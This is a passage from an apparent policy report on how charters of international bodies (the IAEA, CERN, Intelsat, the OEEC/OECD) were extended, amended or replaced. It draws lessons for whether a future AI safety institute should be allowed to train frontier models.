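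Legal authority did not guarantee quick cooperation. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) reports that the agency sent a questionnaire about national nuclear accounting systems to 59 states and two regional bodies. By the end of July 1996, the agency had received 25 replies.

Part 2 took longer. The staff circulated a draft protocol in December 1995 and revised it twice. In July 1996 representatives of 61 states began going through the text article by article. According to the IAEA, the Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, nearly two years after it let Part 1 go ahead. The protocol bound only the states that chose to sign it. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but Brazil had still not signed one by 2025.

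Members argued about the cost almost as much as about the law. The staff estimated that sampling would cost $2.6 million a year under Part 1 and another $2.6 million under Part 2, but expected savings elsewhere to pay for the reforms in the long run. India's governor doubted this, pointing out that safeguards spending had risen fifteen-fold in about twenty years. Sudan's representative, speaking for a large group of developing countries, wanted an assurance that the money would not come out of technical aid, the part of the agency's work that many of them valued most. An AI institute that moved into training models could expect a similar complaint from members who had joined for the testing.

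The agency's staff have continued to distinguish new methods from new obligations. When they changed how they planned inspections in individual countries, the agency assured members that the change created no additional rights or obligations and did not reinterpret existing ones (IAEA, 2014).

### New work paid for by volunteers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried that terrorists might steal nuclear material or attack a power plant. The Statute requires the agency to protect material in its own possession against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", but has no clause about guarding states' own material. The Board nevertheless approved a nuclear security programme in March 2002. States could ask for advice, training or equipment without signing a new treaty. Most of the money came from members' voluntary contributions to a new Nuclear Security Fund.

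Voluntary funding made the programme easier to accept, since a government that thought it unnecessary didn't have to pay for it. Later the agency moved some of the costs into its regular budget, so every member had to help pay for work that had begun on donations. But under the Statute, voluntary contributions go into a general fund, and the Board needs the General Conference's approval for how it uses that money, so a donor can't start a new activity alone by offering to pay for it.

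The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers also gave the agency new work. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and additional checks, including some on the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The UN Security Council asked the agency to verify the deal, and the Board authorised the work in August 2015, provided that money was available. Article III.A.5 allows the agency to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request, so other members did not have to sign anything.

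The agency estimated that monitoring the Iran nuclear deal would cost about €9.2 million a year, and at first expected donors to provide most of it. Donors were already providing about a fifth of the agency's safeguards funding, with €31.8 million in extra contributions on top of €131 million in regular funding (IAEA, 2015). Keeping Iran's consent proved harder than raising the money. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures, about five years after they had begun.

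### The nuclear bank that states did not fill

All these expansions concerned inspection, advice or protection. The founders had also planned for the agency to hold nuclear material, but that function went mostly unused for half a century.

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that its chief purpose was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of fissile material (uranium and plutonium usable in bombs) until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out attack. By 1957, according to Fischer, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was a near-term prospect.

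The Statute still gives the agency the legal powers to run such a bank. Members can give the agency fissile material, which it can store in its own depots and allocate to projects. It must spread its stocks so that no country or region holds too much. It can acquire any plant or equipment useful for its functions if what is otherwise available in the area is inadequate or offered on unsatisfactory terms. It can also require some projects under its safeguards to deposit surplus plutonium with it.

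Two other provisions help explain why so little came of this. Under the first, members "may" provide fissile material in whatever quantities "they deem advisable", so none has to provide any. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in the early years, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but little of it moved through the agency. Suppliers generally preferred to deal with customers directly, which let them choose the customers, set the terms and earn the political credit.

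The second provision, on funding, lets the Board bill all members for staff, meetings and safeguards. The agency may also acquire materials and facilities, including a nuclear plant, but members don't have to fund these purchases, so the agency has to charge users or find donors.

The agency acquired laboratories, including one at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, that analyses inspection samples. It added a clean laboratory there in the 1990s because environmental sampling required one. Members were evidently willing to let the agency own specialised equipment when it supported inspections they already wanted.

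The IAEA eventually created a nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The bank holds low-enriched uranium, which can fuel ordinary power reactors but can't be used in a bomb without much more enrichment. A country that loses its normal supply for political reasons can buy fuel from the bank as a last resort if it meets the safeguards conditions. The bank is meant to reassure countries that they don't need their own enrichment plants, which can also produce uranium for weapons.

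The first large offer of money for the bank came from an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In September 2006 it offered $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, if states added another $100 million and the agency approved the bank. The United States pledged about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The pledges reached the target by March 2009.

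The Board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Some developing countries had worried that guaranteed supplies would become an excuse for restricting their own right to enrich uranium. The agency then needed a site and a host agreement covering matters such as its legal rights there and responsibility for safety and security. It signed that agreement with Kazakhstan in August 2015. It also needed transit arrangements, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The building opened in August 2017, and the uranium arrived in two shipments from commercial suppliers in October and December 2019.

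The project took thirteen years from the first pledge and nine from the Board's approval, even though the Agency had had the legal power since 1957, the money was available early and nobody on the Board voted against it. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes, about enough for one full load of fuel in a large reactor.

Russia set up a similar reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, much faster because the agency let it keep custody of the uranium. The Board approved the reserve in November 2009, and Russia had stocked it with 120 tonnes by the end of 2010. Russia supplied the uranium, stored it and paid for it, while the agency gained the right to decide when an eligible country should receive some.

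### How far the comparison with AI goes

Programme 93+2 is the most useful part of this history for an AI safety institute. Founders could tell the institute to assess every major new activity measure by measure, as that programme did, and to publish the charter clause that supports each measure. Much new testing would probably fall under existing authority, especially if the charter had a clause like the one that allowed environmental sampling. Inspecting a company's data centre or demanding its training records would impose new obligations on outsiders, so it would need new consent or a law.

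Training a frontier model fits this sorting less well. It would not necessarily require access to a member's territory or a company's secrets, so the main issue would be whether the institute's charter allowed it, and then who would provide the money and chips. The fuel bank is a closer parallel. The agency had clear permission to own fuel and plants, but it needed donors, a host country and a long time to use that permission on a modest scale.

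Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes two separate bodies. An International AI Agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, promote research and access to AI, and monitor safeguards. A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models. Belfield finds the nuclear comparison appealing because frontier training depends on scarce chips and large, visible data centres. These features make a good case for copying the IAEA's inspections, but a much weaker one for turning an inspector into a developer, which Belfield doesn't propose.

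The IAEA grew mainly as an inspector and provider of services, and it never became a builder of power reactors. The Statute's words "any operation or service useful in" nuclear research would arguably have covered a small demonstration reactor, but not a bomb, because the Statute limits these functions to peaceful purposes. The agency's history is good evidence that a body can inspect far more than its founders expected without a change to its list of functions. It is weak evidence about whether members would let an inspector build the technology, although the IAEA's members had this broad wording available for nearly seventy years and did not use it that way.

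Several differences could make development easier for an AI institute. It could buy or rent chips on the open market, subject to supply and export controls, whereas the early IAEA depended on a few governments for fissile material. Middle-sized countries without a frontier company might also be more willing to pay for a shared model than nuclear suppliers were to share their trade. Other differences would make development harder. The fuel bank cost about $150 million, but a frontier model could cost billions, which a group of donors like the one behind the bank could not nearly cover. Uranium can also be stored for decades and still be useful, whereas a data centre that took nine years to approve, site and fill would open with a plan several generations out of date.

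Founders who want to keep development possible would therefore have to do more than authorise it. They could name a host in advance, agree on the site's legal status, and decide whether all members or only volunteers would pay. For founders who want to prevent development, gifts are a risk. If the charter has a broad research clause and lets a simple majority accept earmarked donations, a few rich members or a private donor could make development look free to everyone else. Requiring unanimous consent for any gift of money or compute above a set share of the budget would prevent this.

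The Statute also requires the agency's inspectors to examine the agency's own operations. They must check both safety and whether nuclear material in its custody could serve a military purpose, and the agency must correct any failure at once. An AI institute with its own frontier model would need at least this kind of internal inspection, and probably outside testers as well, since inspectors who report to the same director as the builders may find it hard to delay a launch.

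## Amendment procedures, review dates and temporary charters

If an institute's charter plainly forbids training frontier models, even a generous reading of the text can't permit it, so the members have to amend the charter first. The IAEA took on new work without amending its list of functions, but none of that work broke a clear prohibition.

Amending a treaty usually takes four steps. A member proposes a new text, which the organisation circulates some months before the members' representatives meet to vote on it. If they adopt it, each government has to ratify it and send a formal notice of acceptance to whoever keeps the treaty's official records. The amendment enters into force when enough notices have arrived.

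An amendment can pass the vote and still fail at ratification, because a government that does nothing has no effect on the vote but counts against ratification. Under the IAEA's Statute, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can adopt an amendment, but two-thirds of all members must then accept it. A majority of members makes a quorum, so in an organisation of 180 members, a meeting of 91 could adopt an amendment with 61 votes, and it would still need 120 acceptances.

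### What happens to a member that refuses

Charters differ most in how they treat a member that opposes an amendment. The IAEA's Statute lets two-thirds of the members bind the rest, whereas CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives every member a veto.

| Step | IAEA (Article XVIII) | CERN (Article X) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Any member, at least 90 days before the meeting | Any member, at least three months before the discussion |
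| Vote | Two-thirds of those voting, after comments from the Board | Simple majority in the Council, which recommends the change |
| Acceptance | Two-thirds of all members | All members, in writing |
| Entry into force | Once enough members have accepted | 30 days after the last acceptance arrives |
| A member that refuses | Has to comply or leave | Blocks the amendment |

An IAEA member that won't accept an amendment can leave by giving written notice, though it still owes its contribution for that year. American legislators prepared for this from the start, in their August 1957 law on taking part in the agency. The law, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), refers to the Statute's amendment clause and provides for an orderly end to American participation.

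The right to leave can work as an informal veto for a member that the others can't do without. If one country paid half of an AI institute's budget or hosted its only data centre, the other members probably wouldn't outvote it, even if the charter allowed them to.

The 1940s constitution of the International Refugee Organization, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, let two-thirds of the members amend it, but an amendment that created new obligations bound only the members that accepted it. A draft charter from the same decade for an International Trade Organization, which was never created, was much harsher. In the version held by the same library, the members' conference could decide that an amendment was so important that any member that had not accepted it by a deadline had to withdraw.

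The refugee organisation's rule suits amendments that place a separate obligation on each member, such as opening its companies to inspection. It works less well for amendments that allow model development, because an institute either trains a frontier model or doesn't. The charter can exempt a reluctant member from paying, but that member will still belong to an organisation that builds the technology.

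### How much the threshold matters

Suppose a joint institute has ten members, and each is 90% likely to accept an amendment that allows it to build AI models. If the members decide independently, the amendment has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing under a rule that requires all ten to accept, and about a 99% chance under a rule that requires at least seven.

If each of the ten members is 70% likely to accept, a unanimity rule is met about 3% of the time and the seven-of-ten rule about 65% of the time.

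Real governments don't decide independently, because they consult their allies, follow larger countries and react to the same news. The table shows how the results change if the members form two blocs of five or a single bloc of ten.

| How members decide | Unanimity | Seven of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, each 90% likely to accept | 35% | 99% |
| Independently, each 70% likely to accept | 3% | 65% |
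| Two blocs of five, each bloc 90% likely to accept | 81% | 81% |
| Two blocs of five, each bloc 70% likely to accept | 49% | 49% |
| All ten together, 90% likely to accept | 90% | 90% |

Bloc voting makes unanimity easier to reach, because fewer separate decisions could produce a vote against. It usually makes the seven-of-ten rule harder to satisfy at these odds, because losing one bloc of five leaves only five votes, and even a bloc of four can veto a change. Founders choosing a threshold should therefore work out which members are likely to vote together and whether any such group could block a change by itself.

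These figures also apply only if the text stays the same throughout. In practice, supporters can rewrite an amendment, or offer a reluctant government something in return, until everyone agrees. This makes unanimity more likely than 35%, but it takes longer, and the last government to agree can ask for a lot.

A high threshold for amendments protects whatever the charter already contains, whether that is a ban on building models or permission to build them. If the charter allows development and amendments require unanimity, members who later come to think that building models was a mistake will need everyone's consent to stop it by amendment.

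### The atomic energy agency's amendments

The IAEA's published edition of its Statute lists three amendments in force, all to Article VI, on the membership of the Board of Governors. They took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989.

A fourth change to the same article has been awaiting acceptance by members since 1 October 1999. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) sets out the text the General Conference approved, which would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reports that 68 of the 120 members needed had accepted it by June 2025.

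Of the 68 acceptances listed in the 2025 report, 41 came by the end of 2004, and the other 27 took more than twenty years. The agency kept admitting members, which raised the number of acceptances required. In 2013, the IAEA counted 55 acceptances out of the 106 needed. The count was 62 out of 114 in IAEA (2019) and still 62 in IAEA (2021), by which time the requirement had risen to 116. Between 2013 and 2025 the amendment gained 13 acceptances while the requirement rose by 14, leaving it one acceptance further from the number it needed.

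The number of acceptances required is still rising. In September 2026, the General Conference approved Timor-Leste's application to become the 182nd member, according to 华声在线's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), a Chinese news report. With 182 members, the amendment would need 122 acceptances.

Even those would not be enough, because the 1999 resolution also requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by 90% of those voting, a list assigning every member to a geographical area. If all 35 governors voted, four could block the list.

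It is hard to tell how much of this delay comes from opposition. The United States, Russia, China and India are missing from the list of acceptances, and a larger Board would dilute the votes of countries that usually sit on it. But the agency's other pending amendment, also from 1999, would only replace annual budgets with two-year ones. IAEA's *Amendement de l’article XIV.A du Statut* (2025) notes that annual budgeting takes considerable resources that members and staff could use for other things. That amendment has 62 acceptances, and gained none in the year before the report. Few governments are likely to feel strongly about two-year budgets, so a lack of urgency seems a more likely explanation than reluctance.

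An amendment that let an AI institute train frontier models would get far more attention than either of these, so governments would probably answer sooner, though some would refuse. Founders could at least keep the requirement from rising by counting only the states that were members when the amendment was adopted, and set a deadline for replies.

### How CERN got permission for a second laboratory

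CERN's members managed to agree unanimously on an amendment concerning a large building project. The *Convention for the establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as printed in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series, limited CERN to a list of activities. Its basic programme was to build one international laboratory. In the 1960s CERN wanted a much more powerful accelerator at a second laboratory. The Council recommended the amendment in December 1967, and it took effect just over three years later, on 17 January 1971.

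The new text allows "one or more" laboratories. It names the planned accelerator and lets the Council approve "any other programme" within CERN's list of activities by a vote of two-thirds of all the members. The members used one unanimous amendment to make later expansions easier. A third laboratory for particle physics would not need another amendment, though work in a different field still would.

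CERN's revised convention has members pay only for the programmes they take part in, so a government could accept the amendment without agreeing to fund the new accelerator. That probably made unanimity easier to reach. CERN also had only about a dozen members, all in Europe, and a bigger accelerator served the purpose they had joined for. An AI institute that moved from testing AI models to training them would be asking its members to accept a more controversial change.

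### Ways to schedule or simplify change

Some parts of a charter go out of date much faster than others. CERN's founders put the detailed budget rules in a separate Financial Protocol, which the Council can amend by a two-thirds majority as long as the change doesn't conflict with the convention. The Council first used this power on 8 October 1954, nine days after the convention took effect, and the change applied the same day. The Council revised the protocol again in December 1970 for the second laboratory, and that change took effect 26 days later.

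An AI institute could put the definition of a frontier model and its accompanying tests in such an annex. To keep the council from quietly loosening a ban by changing the definition, the charter could require a unanimous vote for changes that loosen the ban but only a two-thirds vote for changes that tighten it.

Some charters set a higher threshold for amending certain clauses. The Common Fund for Commodities, an intergovernmental body that supports producers of raw materials, requires all members to accept some amendments. Its members decided to adopt a set of amendments together, which required unanimity for all of them (Common Fund for Commodities, 2026). Combining amendments can help members trade concessions, but it also lets a single member hold up changes that would otherwise have passed.

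Founders who protect a ban on development in this way also have to protect the amendment clause itself. Otherwise two-thirds of the members could amend that clause to remove the special threshold, then repeal the ban with an ordinary vote.

A review conference guarantees only a discussion. The IAEA's Statute put the question of a general review on the agenda of the fifth annual session, and a majority of those voting could schedule the review for the following year. Any resulting change would still need the usual two-thirds vote and ratifications. But a fixed date can be useful, because no government has to explain why it raised an awkward subject.

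An expiry date puts more pressure on the members, because the arrangement ends if they do nothing. CERN began under a temporary agreement, signed in February 1952, which set up a council to plan the laboratory. The states had to extend that agreement on 30 June 1953, the day before the permanent convention opened for signature. The convention took another fifteen months to enter into force. The temporary charter ran out before its replacement was ready, even though the group of countries was fairly small and wanted the same thing.

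An expiry date for the whole institute risks giving every member a veto over its renewal. A government that wants a concession can threaten to let the institute close, which would hurt the testing that other members value. Founders can avoid this by making the institute permanent and putting an expiry date on only one of its powers. For example, they could allow the institute to train frontier models for five years, after which the permission lapses unless two-thirds of the members renew it.

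### Intelsat's temporary charter

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, is the best-known example of states founding an organisation under a temporary charter and promising to negotiate a permanent one. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes its history in detail.

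In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a global system with other countries. The government also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would probably have served mainly rich countries. The government negotiated with a European bloc, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

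The governments signed the interim agreements in August 1964 and avoided the usual wait for ratification. Under the treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the arrangements took effect as soon as two governments had signed without reserving the right to approve it later. Others could apply the treaty provisionally while their approval was pending.

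COMSAT managed the system under a committee in which votes depended on each member's share of the costs. The governments based the shares on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1% at the start and no lower than 50.5% later. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the treaty allowed newcomers up to 17% of the total, which would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. A starting share of about 61% would be consistent with the 50.5% minimum.

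The committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, it decided most questions by a majority of votes cast, which the United States could supply alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The American share was 61%, so these decisions needed 73.5%. They therefore required the support of both the United States and some of the other members, who had about 39% between them.

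For certain urgent decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. According to Forethought, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay the first satellites but not stop them. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

European governments accepted these terms partly because the treaty provided for a renegotiation. By 1 January 1969 the committee had to submit a report on permanent arrangements that included "all shades of opinion". The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the parties were to aim for a permanent treaty by 1 January 1970. The new arrangements had to protect existing investments and let every party contribute to general policy. The interim agreement stayed in force until these arrangements took effect.

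The first steps happened on time. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference opened the following February. Negotiations then slowed. Delegates met through 1969 and 1970, and Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the final text. The conference agreed on that text in May 1971, and two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972. The permanent agreements entered into force in February 1973, three years after the target.

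The permanent treaty, INTELSAT (1971), reduced American control considerably. It limited the United States to 40% of the votes, whatever its use of the system, and required COMSAT to stop managing the system by 1979. An Assembly of Parties gave each state one vote and decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The treaty also gave members a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

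### Forethought's proposal for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement to AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The details are tentative, but the note includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", which would build AGI from the start.

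The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. The project would hire one or more companies to train its models, and members would agree not to do frontier training outside the project without permission. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders together would own 15%. Countries that obeyed the project's rules would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes would follow share ownership, except that companies would not vote.

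The treaty would be an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide when AGI had been developed.

Treaty amendments would need two-thirds of the votes. If all the shares carried votes, the United States could block any amendment, and with all eight other founders it would have 67%, just enough to pass one. But the draft doesn't say how to count the companies' shares. If companies bought the full 23% available to them and those shares didn't count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty alone. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits that requirement, so anyone using the text would need to add it.

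### Whether a promise to renegotiate keeps options open

Intelsat's members did renegotiate, and the most powerful, the United States, gave up a good deal. This is evidence that a temporary charter need not become permanent. But the United States had already made the choices it cared about most. Under the interim agreements it got the geostationary satellites it wanted, which stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations. According to Forethought, the American government knowingly traded later influence for speed and early control, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. By the time the permanent treaty took effect, the global system had been running for more than three years.

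The circumstances also favoured the Europeans. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so waiting would strengthen Europe's position. The United States also needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

With AI, bargaining power could shift the other way. Forethought points out that the United States depends on allies for chip production more than it ever did for satellites, which gives those allies a strong position now. It acknowledges that this could change if the United States built up its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to develop AGI. If the country's lead also grew, it would have little reason to accept a smaller share later.

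The timing is also a problem, because Forethought thinks systems far more capable than people might follow AGI very soon. If so, a deadline five years after AGI would come after the most important decisions, much as the 1973 treaty came after the choice of satellite. Forethought's main proposal would give the other founders some protection in the meantime, including the ability to switch off the project's data centres, though the draft treaty leaves out the switches. Those safeguards would matter more to the eventual negotiation than the promise to hold it, because the allies would still have something to bargain with.

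For a safety institute that starts with testing, the most important choice is what happens if the members miss the deadline for agreeing on a permanent charter. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force, which suited the country that liked them best. If an institute's temporary charter forbids development and continues until the members agree on a new one, opponents of development can keep the ban by refusing to agree. If the temporary charter allows development, its supporters gain from delay, because each year of training models gives them more staff and equipment to defend.

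Founders who are undecided about letting the institute train models could ban training at first and schedule a decision after three years. The charter could require an independent report six months before the decision and name a government that must call the meeting. It would also need to set the voting rule in advance, because otherwise the members would first have to agree on how to decide. If the founders chose a temporary permission instead, the charter would have to specify what happens to any model the institute has trained when the permission expires, since the model's weights would still exist.

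## How the OEEC, the Marshall Plan organisation, became the OECD

Western European governments founded the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in 1948 to run their side of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War. Its charter had no amendment procedure, but in 1961 its members changed its aims, membership and name by reconstitution, which means giving an existing organisation a new charter while its legal personality continues. It became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with the United States and Canada as full members. The members of an AI safety institute could use the same method if its charter did not allow it to train models.

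### Room to grow under the 1948 convention

Sixteen governments and the commanders of the western occupation zones in Germany signed the OEEC's charter in Paris on 16 April 1948. In the text printed in the United Nations' *Convention for European Economic Co-operation* (1973), the organisation's aim is "a sound European economy" achieved through its members' cooperation. Making the Marshall Plan succeed was only an "immediate task", so the organisation could continue after the aid ended. Article 12 lists four functions and allows the organisation to assume "such other functions as may be agreed".

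Other articles made that sentence easy to use. A Council of all the members could set up any committees or "other bodies" that the organisation's functions required. Its decisions normally needed every member's agreement, but a government could declare itself not interested in a subject and abstain, in which case the decision bound only the others. The members could therefore add a function without a new treaty if nobody objected.

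The convention had no article on amendments. Under general treaty law, the parties could still change it if they all agreed, but a majority could not change it for the rest.

Most of the OEEC's work grew out of Council decisions. Hahn (1962) notes in *Continuity in the Law of International Organization* that the convention was vague about the organisation's functions, except those connected with American aid, and that the Council supplied the detail later. In 1950, for example, the Council adopted a code under which members removed limits on the quantities of goods they imported from one another. Members eventually freed nearly 95% of private imports from these limits.

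After the war, European countries traded under agreements between pairs of governments, each of which had to keep its trade with the other roughly in balance. To ease this constraint, the OEEC's members created the European Payments Union in September 1950, with effect from July, according to CVCE (2012), a research centre on European history. Each month the union added up what each member owed the others and what they owed it, leaving that member with a single debt to the union or claim on it. If France owed Belgium $30 million and Italy owed France $20 million, France settled $10 million with the union, partly on credit and partly in gold or dollars. The United States provided $350 million in working capital, after which the union ran without further American money.

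In 1953 the OEEC set up a European Productivity Agency, which made training films, ran library services and sent European experts to study American methods. The European Nuclear Energy Agency followed in December 1957 and organised joint nuclear projects. An office to deal with the shortage of scientists and engineers opened in 1958.

These bodies were branches of the OEEC and had no legal personality of their own, so only the OEEC could own property and sign contracts on their behalf. The members could create or close a branch fairly easily because they didn't have to found or dissolve a separate organisation.

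The convention required unanimity but also let members agree on other voting methods "for special cases". They used this exception to give the payments union a managing board of seven experts, any four of whom could make decisions that bound every member of the union. The productivity agency's governing body could approve projects by majority, though a country could object to a project on its own territory. An AI institute with a unanimity rule could similarly set up a programme with one unanimous vote and then run it by majority vote.

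It is hard to tell how much the sentence about "other functions" contributed to this growth. The payments union had its own agreement, and the 1948 convention had already committed members to seek a wider payments system. Work on productivity and nuclear energy arguably served "a sound European economy" anyway. The sentence may have helped mainly by making it harder for a reluctant government to call new work illegitimate.

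### Why the members wanted a new charter

The OEEC had largely achieved its original purpose by 1959. In a memorandum asking parliament to approve the new treaty, the Belgian government described three changes (Chambre des Représentants, *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention*, 1961). Most members' currencies had become convertible at the end of 1958, which left the OEEC with less to do on payments. Many countries, especially in Africa, were becoming independent and needed aid. Communist economies were expanding and competing for trade.

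Western Europe had also split into two trade blocs. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed the European Economic Community, and Britain and six other countries were forming the European Free Trade Association. People called them the Six and the Seven. The OEEC had hosted talks on a free trade area covering both groups, but the talks collapsed in December 1958. Hahn describes the failure to settle this dispute as the beginning of the end for the OEEC.

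American officials wanted to prevent a European trade deal that discriminated against American goods, and they wanted their allies to pay a larger share of aid to poor countries. The United States and Canada had been associate members of the OEEC since 1950 and did almost everything full members did except vote. They could not become full members under the existing text because Article 25 let only European countries join. The clause on new functions could not be used to admit them because it did not cover membership.

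The members could have solved that problem by deleting the word "European". Hahn thinks an ordinary amending treaty might have been enough for the whole reform, as it had been when the International Labour Organization revised its constitution in 1945 and 1946. He attributes the choice of a new convention mainly to the American and Canadian negotiators, who argued that their parliaments and voters would more readily accept joining an organisation with a new name and partly new functions than an old one whose rules and customs others had developed.

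The Europeans disagreed about how much of the OEEC to keep. Masujima (1999) reconstructed the negotiations from government archives in *Europe, America, and Developing Countries*. Sweden's representative wanted to further the OEEC's work and certainly not to replace the organisation. The American negotiator, Douglas Dillon, told the French foreign minister privately that "the OEEC is dead". The Americans later changed "successor organisation" in their draft resolution to "reconstituted organisation".

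The new word suited both sides because it could mean a continuation or a fresh start. When Selwyn Lloyd, the British chancellor, reported the signing to Parliament, he described the plan as "remodelling" the OEEC, and in the next sentence called the OECD its "successor" (Hansard, 1960).

### Twenty months of negotiation and ratification

In December 1959 the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany met in Paris and called for closer economic cooperation. Representatives of 20 governments (the OEEC's 18 members plus the United States and Canada) adopted three resolutions on 14 January 1960. The governments set up an aid group of eight countries, a committee on trade problems, and a group of experts to plan the OEEC's reform.

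The governments argued about the expert group's size and independence because they disagreed about who should control the reform. According to Masujima, Switzerland proposed seven experts working under the OEEC, while the United States wanted three who would be independent of it. The governments settled on four independent experts, one each from the United States, Britain, France and Greece, who reported to all 20 governments. In its April report, this Group of Four proposed that the OEEC become the OECD.

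The aid group was informal, so the eight countries could start meeting in 1960, outside the old charter and before the new treaty took effect. They soon brought in Japan. Once the treaty was in force, the OECD absorbed the group as its Development Assistance Committee, and Japan sat on the committee before it was a member of the OECD.

The powers of the new organisation caused more trouble. The United States first proposed that it should only make recommendations, which several European governments feared would make it weak. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* (1960), Herter explained that the OEEC's power to take binding decisions was less alarming than it sounded, because decisions needed unanimity, a country could declare itself not interested, and governments carried out a decision only after following their own constitutional procedures. The United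 States eventually accepted a similar arrangement. Masujima gives much of the credit to Sweden and Switzerland, two small countries that had persistently defended the OEEC's powers.

The Americans also wanted the new charter to be "as simple, general and flexible as possible", so that the organisation could adapt as its members' problems changed (Foreign Relations of the United States' *Telegram From the Mission at the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, 1960). They largely got such a charter. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) has 21 mostly short articles. Its three broad aims are economic growth among the members, economic expansion in developing countries, and more world trade. It has no equivalent of the OEEC's list of functions. The Council may create any subsidiary bodies "required for the achievement of the aims",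 a power it later used to set up the International Energy Agency. Like the OEEC's charter, the convention has no amendment article.

Ministers settled the main trade dispute in July 1960 and appointed a Preparatory Committee of all 20 governments to finish the treaty and review the OEEC's existing decisions. Thorkil Kristensen, a former Danish finance minister, chaired the committee and also became secretary-general of the OEEC and the designated head of the OECD.

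The 20 governments signed the new convention on 14 December 1960. On the same day, the OEEC's 18 members signed a separate protocol replacing the 1948 convention, which the United States and Canada had never joined. Hahn thinks international law did not strictly require this protocol. But several governments' constitutions did not let them revise a treaty by implication, and the Americans and Canadians wanted the new convention to look like a new venture.

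The negotiators made it hard for slow parliaments to delay the change. If all 20 signatories ratified before 30 September 1961, the convention would take effect at once. Otherwise, it would take effect on that date if at least 15 had ratified, but only for those countries. The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1962) confirms that the 15-country rule applied. The OEEC's 1948 convention ended on 30 September 1961 for all 18 of its members, whether or not they had ratified the new one. Signatories that had not yet ratified could take part in the OECD's work on terms agreed with the organisation.

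The change took a little over 20 months from the January resolutions. By comparison, CERN's members needed just over three years to bring one amendment into force, and the IAEA's members have been considering a larger Board since 1999. The OECD's founders had a deadline, a threshold below unanimity and strong American interest. Governments can move this quickly when they are keen, but an average reform would probably take longer.

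### What continued and what lapsed

Hahn, who worked as a legal adviser at both organisations, distinguishes continuity of the legal person from continuity of the subject matter. The first is whether the same organisation still owns the building and owes the money, and the second is whether it still does the same work under the same rules. Under Article 15 of the OECD's convention, the OEEC's legal personality continued in the OECD, but its decisions, recommendations and resolutions lapsed unless the new Council approved them.

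The OECD avoided a good deal of paperwork by remaining the same legal person as the OEEC. The Group of Four worried that a new organisation would not automatically inherit the OEEC's property, leases, staff savings fund, treaties or the money it held in trust for a European credit fund. Under Article 15, none of these had to be transferred. The OECD kept the Paris headquarters, and officials only had to correct the owner's name in the French property registers. Hahn suspects that the experts exaggerated the difficulties of creating a new organisation, and notes that sorting through the old decisions turned out to be much more complicated than anyone had expected.

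Staff contracts also continued, but the secretary-general could still dismiss people under the existing staff rules if their work disappeared. An assembly of European parliamentarians later complained that those who lost their jobs had received too little compensation.

The Preparatory Committee sorted the OEEC's decisions into four groups:

1. decisions to keep with only changes of wording, such as the names of committees;
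2. decisions to keep with changes of substance;
3. decisions to let lapse, while continuing some of the activities or principles in them or considering them further;
4. decisions to let lapse entirely.

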